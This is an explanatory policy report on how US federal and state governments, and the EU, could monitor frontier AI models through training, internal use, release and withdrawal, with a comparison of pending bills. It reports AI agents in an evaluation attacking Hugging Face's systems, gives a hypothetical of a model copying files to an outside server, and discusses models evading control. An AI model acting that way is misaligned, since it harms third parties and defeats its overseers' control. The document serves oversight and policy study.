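# Federal Monitoring of Frontier AI Across Its Lifecycle and What Developers Would Have to Reveal

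## What does lifecycle monitoring mean, and why do developers know more than government?

Lifecycle monitoring is government oversight that follows an AI model through training, use inside the company, release and later modification, instead of examining it once before release. In the United States it is still a proposal. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, but it was unclear on 1 December what form the party's AI plans would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

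Developers, the companies that train AI models, know a great deal about their models that government does not. The monitoring proposals try to narrow that gap for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

"Most capable" is too vague for a legal definition, so drafters have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, a frontier model is a broadly adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, used the same figure. Under its definition, a large data centre has a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At exactly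 10^20 operations a second, a centre would reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days, but real runs would take longer because chips do not sustain their theoretical maximum.

### From computing contract to withdrawal

A model's lifecycle begins when the developer decides how large a model to train, on what data and for what purpose. The developer then builds or rents a data centre. Its managers know the whole plan, while the chip seller or cloud provider knows the size of the order but not necessarily what the customer means to train. The government learns about the plan or the order only if someone reports it.

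The first large training run can last for months. Software feeds the model a vast body of data and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Engineers track the model's error and test saved copies throughout training. A cloud provider sees busy machines and a large electricity bill, which are some evidence that a run is under way but show very little about the model it is producing.

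Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. This stage shapes which skills the model shows and how it behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. The developer knows what it rewarded, which tests it ran, and what earlier versions would do before refusal training. An outsider who sees only the finished product can only guess at most of this.

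Internal deployment often starts before public release. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building its successor. They see how it behaves with real tools and permissions, while people outside may not know that it exists. This stage has only recently drawn attention in Washington. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to*).

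Release narrows the developer's information advantage for a while. Thousands of users, researchers and competitors start probing the model, and together they will find things the developer missed. They still do not see the version without safeguards or any test results the developer chose not to publish.

Then the developer modifies the model. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a substantial modification are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of a weight, and a new feature, where the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer knows what it changed, but a customer may notice only that the answers are different. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer track the model either, because anyone can retrain a copy on their own machines.

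The last stage of the lifecycle is withdrawal, which is not always the developer's choice. CNA reports that in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Outsiders can confirm that a public service has stopped, but they cannot easily confirm that the company has stopped running the model on its own servers.

### Two forms of the information gap, and a third case

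Economists call this kind of imbalance information asymmetry. In a house sale, for example, the seller knows that the cellar floods every spring, but a buyer who visits in August does not. A fact like this, about the thing itself, is called hidden information. Hidden action is a fact about what somebody did or failed to do, as when the seller claims that an electrician rewired the house but the old wires only got new sockets.

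With a frontier model, the hidden information is what the model can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in software or guide a novice through a dangerous experiment. Hidden action is the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised, gave them enough time, or moved its own danger threshold after a bad result.

An agency with access to a model can learn some of what the developer knows about the model's abilities by testing it. But no test of the finished model will show whether the developer skipped a safety review. Two models could behave identically even if one developer did all of its safety work and the other did almost none. To tell them apart, an examiner needs records and logs, and probably conversations with staff.

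Developers often don't know everything their own models can do, because training does not produce a list of a model's abilities. People discover these abilities by testing, and failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it. A developer can also be unaware of what its systems have already done. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report of August 2026. A duty to disclose could not have made OpenAI report that conclusion during those four days.

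### Disclosure, access and reporting

Government has three basic ways of learning more. Disclosure is information that the developer writes and publishes or hands over. Access lets an outsider examine the models, records, systems or staff directly. An incident report is a notice to government that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 treats them separately. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to disclose material safety and security risks, give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, and report events such as the failure of a critical safeguard.

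A hypothetical example shows why a regulator would want all three. In January a company tells the agency that it keeps its newest model on machines with no internet connection, and the agency has only the company's word for this. In February examiners inspect the network, test the model and find everything as described. In April an engineer connects the machines to the internet to speed up an experiment, and the model uses the connection to copy files to an outside server.

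The January statement was true when the company made it, and the February inspection was sound, but the agency needs an incident report to learn of the April event. That report is the company's own account, so someone needs access again, this time to the logs, to check it. The company also plans to start training a much larger model in June. An inspection of the current model would probably not reveal that plan, and the plan is not an incident, so the agency will learn of it only if the company is required to disclose its plans.

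### Where the idea came from

In 2023, senators and witnesses at a Senate hearing proposed federal oversight of AI. At the hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing and testing "for development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). Gary Marcus, who also testified, wanted an agency able to review systems both before and after release, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two days later, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced a bill to create a commission on digital platforms, revised to address AI more explicitly, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers, audit them and require programmes for reporting adverse incidents; AGORA, an online archive of AI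 laws and proposals, has the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The closest precedent for lifecycle monitoring is a two-page plan that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It covered hardware, development and deployment. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would report big purchases, developers would notify the overseer before a training run, and nobody could release a frontier model without a licence. The senators left open whether the overseer should be a coordinating committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. In their covering letter, published in the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), they presented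 the plan as a way to start a dialogue.

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the plan into S. 5616, which lapsed without becoming law. The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with up to 90 days to review a model before deployment and the power to forbid it. Knowingly deploying a forbidden model could have meant ten years in prison. Developers would have had to report on their safety testing and cybersecurity, but the bill dropped the plan's advance notice of training runs, as AGORA's copy of the full text shows. The Office could have forbidden only deployment, which meant giving access "outside the custody of the developer".

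### What a test before release misses

A review just before release comes early enough to address some dangers. For example, a terrorist who wants a model's help with a pathogen cannot get it until he has access to the model. Legislators are still proposing such reviews. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would also require a new review before a developer deploys a substantially modified version. This addresses one weakness of a single test, which is that the model people use next year may not be the one the government examined.

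Other harms can occur without any customer using the model. A thief can copy the weights while the model is still in training. Staff who rely on a flawed model to build and check its successor can pass the flaw on to the new model.

A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The attack did not depend on OpenAI putting a product on sale, so it would not have set off a review that starts only when a developer applies to release a model. In response, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language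 to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

S. 5616 also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which leaves it unclear whether the bill would have applied to a model used only by the developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, since it would require a developer's risk framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally.

### The argument for leaving development alone

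Many people think government should stay out of a model's development altogether. In January 2025, Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated what people do with technology, not how engineers build it (Perault, 2025). No single law governs how computers are made, and the basic protocols of the internet developed without regulatory duties. When someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law holds the attacker responsible, and lawmakers do not respond by regulating hammer factories. Existing law already covers fraud and civil rights violations committed with AI, so Perault would rather invest in prosecutors who can enforce it. He argues that rules on development would mostly burden startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as large companies can.

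*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, student fellows at Dartmouth, takes a middle position. It proposes that a federal agency certify AI systems before deployment, on the model of drug approval, while laboratories remain free to develop any system without permission.

The startup objection is weaker against rules that cover only frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act requires only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue to publish a risk framework. Few startups meet both thresholds, and those that do can pay for legal help.

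The hammer comparison works only if harm always passes through a user. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack did their damage during the developer's own test. Perault could fairly reply that laws against computer intrusion can apply to a developer as well as a customer. But prosecutors can act only on what somebody has noticed. The victim noticed the attack in July, but when a model misbehaves inside the company and the damage stays there, the developer may be the only one able to notice. Monitoring would fill that gap.

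Monitoring is also different from licensing. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would require developers to obtain a licence before training any model above 10^25 operations, and would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. Perault's complaint applies in full to that proposal. A duty to tell an agency about a training run does not stop the run, but it does cost money, and an agency that learns something alarming will come under pressure to act. Opponents of licensing therefore have some reason to be wary of monitoring as well.

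The objection that seems hardest to answer is about definitions. In a later podcast, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and his colleagues Martin Casado and Jai Ramaswamy argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to get around and quickly outdated. Compute thresholds have this problem because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute proved just as dangerous, Congress would have to vote again to bring it under the Act.

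## What can governments already see of frontier AI development?

As of early December 2026, the federal government sees mostly what American developers choose to show it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish or file some information, and the European Union can demand documents and examine models itself. The federal government previously had its own reporting requirement for about a year, and it required more of developers than any federal arrangement does today.

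### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden created the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

Each company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

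Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey companies about the industries that national defence depends on. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started using this power on AI developers.

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions. The Bureau knew of no more than 15 companies that would meet the thresholds for models or clusters.

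Under the six-month window, the hypothetical company that was planning in January for a much larger training run in June would have had to report the plan in its first-quarter filing, before the run began.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reporting worked, because the Defense Production Act restricts the publication of what companies submit in confidence.

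### Testing by agreement

Commerce also has a testing centre, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, so all five leading American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

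The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because the public normally gets only the version with its safeguards on. Some testing can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

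These tests address hidden information. CAISI's announcement contains nothing about inspecting a developer's logs or its records of safety decisions, so the agreements probably help much less with hidden action. The agreements are also voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

The public sees very little of the results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, describes how administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments. White House officials also told it to take down its May announcement. The report relies on unnamed sources, but later events are consistent with it. In August members of Congress started asking why the assessments had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research,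 according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted by the Associated Press doubted its independence from the White House.

Some public work has continued through partners. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Agencies can use it to measure a model, but it does not replace the centre's own reports on particular models.

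According to the Hindustan Times article, the centre still evaluates models internally and works with other agencies. Officials may know a good deal about the models they have tested, but outsiders can no longer check how thorough the tests were or what the tests missed.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Mythos, a model that could find serious software flaws on its own. The administration then considered making government reviews mandatory. Trump postponed signing an order planned for 21 May because he thought parts of it could hinder America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The May draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive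 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

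A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets deadlines for agencies but not for developers. It also forbids using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, permit or approval process.

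Even if every developer took part, the order would leave large gaps. A model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a model kept for the developer's own staff would have no release date. The order provides for government access to models but does not mention training plans or safety records.

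How the arrangement works in practice is much less clear, because the administration has not published the details. It finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company that missed the briefing would have had to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

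Mingyan Liu criticises the order's design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no expert outside government can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors because they hold security clearances and do not depend on developers for money.

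Secrecy about the tests themselves is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. But this does not justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners, and Liu's assessors could check the NSA's work without making the benchmark public.

### Export controls and the claim about blocked releases

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic a letter under export control law requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

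This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation meant to keep American goods and software from foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes as novel both Commerce's position that an AI model falls under these laws and its position that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

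The information behind the letter seems to have come from another American company rather than from the testing agreement or the new order. According to public reporting cited by Mayer Brown, that company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. If both accounts are right, the government acted on a tip that the developer could not properly examine. Export controls let officials stop access to a model but gave them no regular way to learn about models.

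On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. The same day another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

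Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a much broader claim in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal legislation. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim that the criteria are unspecified has good support. The benchmark is classified, the framework was still unpublished in September, and Anthropic says nobody explained the June decision to it in detail.

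ARI's word "regularly" is harder to establish. The two cases from June don't amount to a regular practice, and the second was a request that the developer accepted. But a private request to delay a release might leave no public trace, so ARI could be right even if outsiders can't confirm it.

### The September accord and the auditor deadline

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control inside and around each company.

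The company first monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord is broader than the June order in some ways, because it covers training as well as release, and biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to government. The accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

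The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing". In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor what the companies did, according to the Associated Press.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

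The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it before any auditing had started. The audit could in principle uncover hidden action if the auditor can read logs and interview staff. How much the auditor sees will depend on the contract, which the company writes. The Associated Press points out that leading developers can already limit the access of the outside evaluators they work with, or stop using them.

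### What three states require

The state laws are binding. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI frameworks, including six state bills, and finds that the most demanding proposals failed while those closest to existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the much less demanding SB 53 a year later.

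SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a basic design. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents to the state. The laws also require a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The table below shows how the details differ. Most of these details come from CSIS and from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which appeared before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

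| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Required |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
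| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October. SB 315 would also take effect on 1 January 2027 under Illinois's default rule for bills passed by the end of May, unless the bill sets another date.

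California's SB 53 also covers internal deployment. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The state does not have to release these summaries under its public records law, so the Office can learn about a model that the public has never heard of. But the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and SB 53 does not give the Office power to inspect the model.

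The same confidentiality makes the filings hard to evaluate. The Office's first annual report, which will combine and anonymise information about incidents, is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders have to judge the law mainly by the documents that developers publish.

Critics have already used those documents to check a developer's conduct. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. The group argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were needed only when such skills came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The Midas Project could make its argument only because OpenAI had published the framework, but the dispute was hard to settle because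 OpenAI had also chosen the framework's wording.

According to ARI, the main weakness of the state laws is that they require a framework but do not guarantee that it is good enough. A developer can comply more easily by making modest promises than ambitious ones. Illinois's compulsory audit improves on the other two laws because it should help show whether a company keeps its promises.

The laws may also not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft bill in Congress would block state rules on model development for three years.

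### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers to get information than any of these American arrangements, and it covers more models. Its rules for models with "systemic risk" presumptively apply above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. That power avoids a problem with the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold officials could raise but not lower.

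A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training is finished. Biden's order had a similar purpose, and no US federal rule has replaced it.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can require a developer to provide technical documentation and any other information the Office needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its ordinary software interface or by other means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,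 whichever is higher.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or make binding requests for information until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the Office had to rely largely on companies' cooperation, including through a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety requirements.

The Act's main weakness for lifecycle monitoring is that it generally applies to models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. If a developer used a model only to help its staff in California build the next one, the AI Office might have no clear right to ask about it. SB 53 would still require the developer to send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it made.

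## What would the bills in Congress require developers to reveal?

Bills pending in Congress would give the federal government some of the information that California and the European Union already receive, such as risk frameworks and incident reports. A few would go well beyond that. The bills differ most in whether a developer must wait for the government's decision before releasing a model. Licensing bills require this, while disclosure bills let the developer release the model when it chooses, as long as it files its reports.

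Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The strongest proposals appeared only in November and December 2026, so they are best read as opening drafts for the next Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. Its drafters split it up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules on the most dangerous models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July and which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

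The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

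What a developer must reveal depends on its size. The lowest tier covers any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report is much like the ones the state laws require, and it must include the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments. The company must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

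Large developers, those above the $1 billion spending and $50 million revenue thresholds, must also publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework has to meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which partly addresses ARI's complaint that the state laws don't guarantee a good framework. If a developer changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish a justification. A company that relaxed its own danger threshold after a bad test result would therefore have to disclose the change, though it could act on it first.

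Large developers would also register with the Under Secretary. The registration would cover the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not its models or planned training runs.

The third tier covers very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $5 billion in revenue. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess how developers manage risk.

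### Auditors and IVOs

Large developers need an annual audit, and very large ones also need an IVO. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO also judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. For example, if a company promises in its framework to test a new model for two days before staff start using it, an auditor could confirm that the testing lasted two days, and an IVO could conclude that this was not long enough.

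Both examiners get access to records, systems and staff, so they are the bill's main safeguard against hidden action. The IVO's reports are also harder for the developer to soften. Under the House text, an IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must describe any significant limits on what it could see. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

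The IVO applies an unusual standard, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could therefore defend a larger risk than the developer of a coding assistant could. The bill leaves the Under Secretary and the IVOs to decide how to weigh benefits against risk.

The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary would receive the full annual audit report. One provision requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and another limits access on request to a redacted version. But the bill's general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Unless Congress resolves this conflict, a developer could argue that the Under Secretary, who is responsible for overseeing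 it, has no right to read the whole audit.

The IVO system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days and a licence followed immediately, the deadline for hiring would fall about a year and a half after the bill became law. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, developers would never have to hire an IVO.

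### What the tiers leave out

What a developer must reveal depends heavily on its tier. A hypothetical company that has spent $4 billion on AI in three years and earned $300 million is in the "large" tier, not the "very large" one. It starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in June and releases it in December.

In January the company would not have to notify the government of the training run. After June it would have to send a summary of its own assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal use, at least every three months unless it agrees on another schedule with the Under Secretary. In December it would publish the transparency report. The annual audit might show that the company had broken its own rules. If the company were very large, an IVO could have been reading its records and talking to its staff since January.

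A company without more than $50 million in revenue, its own or its affiliates', would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. It would not need a framework, an audit or quarterly summaries, and it would owe a transparency report only when it gave customers or other outsiders the model to use. A well-funded laboratory that kept its best model for internal use could therefore reveal less than a company selling a weaker one. The revenue test protects small businesses, but the spending test already provides most of that protection.

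### Emergency orders and the November revision

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government broader power to stop a model than the 2024 bill, S. 5616, which would have let it forbid only deployment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. An IVO that identified such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

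The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests, as a present or impending catastrophic *risk*, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. An aggressive Secretary could try to use the power in such a case, though a cautious one might never do so.

The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court in Washington. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Had this been law in June, Commerce might have been unable to use export controls against Anthropic unless it could show it was acting for some other reason.

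Trahan has since rewritten the bill. The new version would place the work in an Office of AI Security within Commerce. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people) and undergo audits on it, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, also addresses recursive self-improvement. These additions matter because the July text requires developers to assess the risks of using a model internally but does not specifically require them to disclose how much of the next model their AI is building.

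Trahan's revision also narrows the bill's effect on state law, overriding only laws that are less strict. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them in November.

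### MONITOR and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared in the first week of December, goes furthest of the three main proposals from late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one.

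Licensing gives developers a stronger incentive to share information, because the regulator can withhold approval until they answer its questions. Under a transparency requirement, a regulator that receives a vague report has to notice that it is vague, ask for more and perhaps go to court. But the threat of a blocked release would be little use against a company that wanted to keep a model for its own staff.

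Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That claim is hard to reconcile with the voluntary June order and the only two publicly known cases of the government limiting access to a model. MONITOR would replace requests and improvised legal powers with a general duty to obtain approval.

The older Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, falls between testing and licensing. It would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before anyone could use their advanced models in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme would be part of the Energy Department. A developer that deployed a model without complying would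 face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

S. 2938 would give examiners a closer look inside a model than a transparency report does. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* lists training data and weights among the subjects of the safety criteria. The programme would also include red-teaming and outside evaluations, and some of the testing could be classified. Access to the data and weights would help examiners study hidden information, but they would still need company records to learn how the developer made its decisions.

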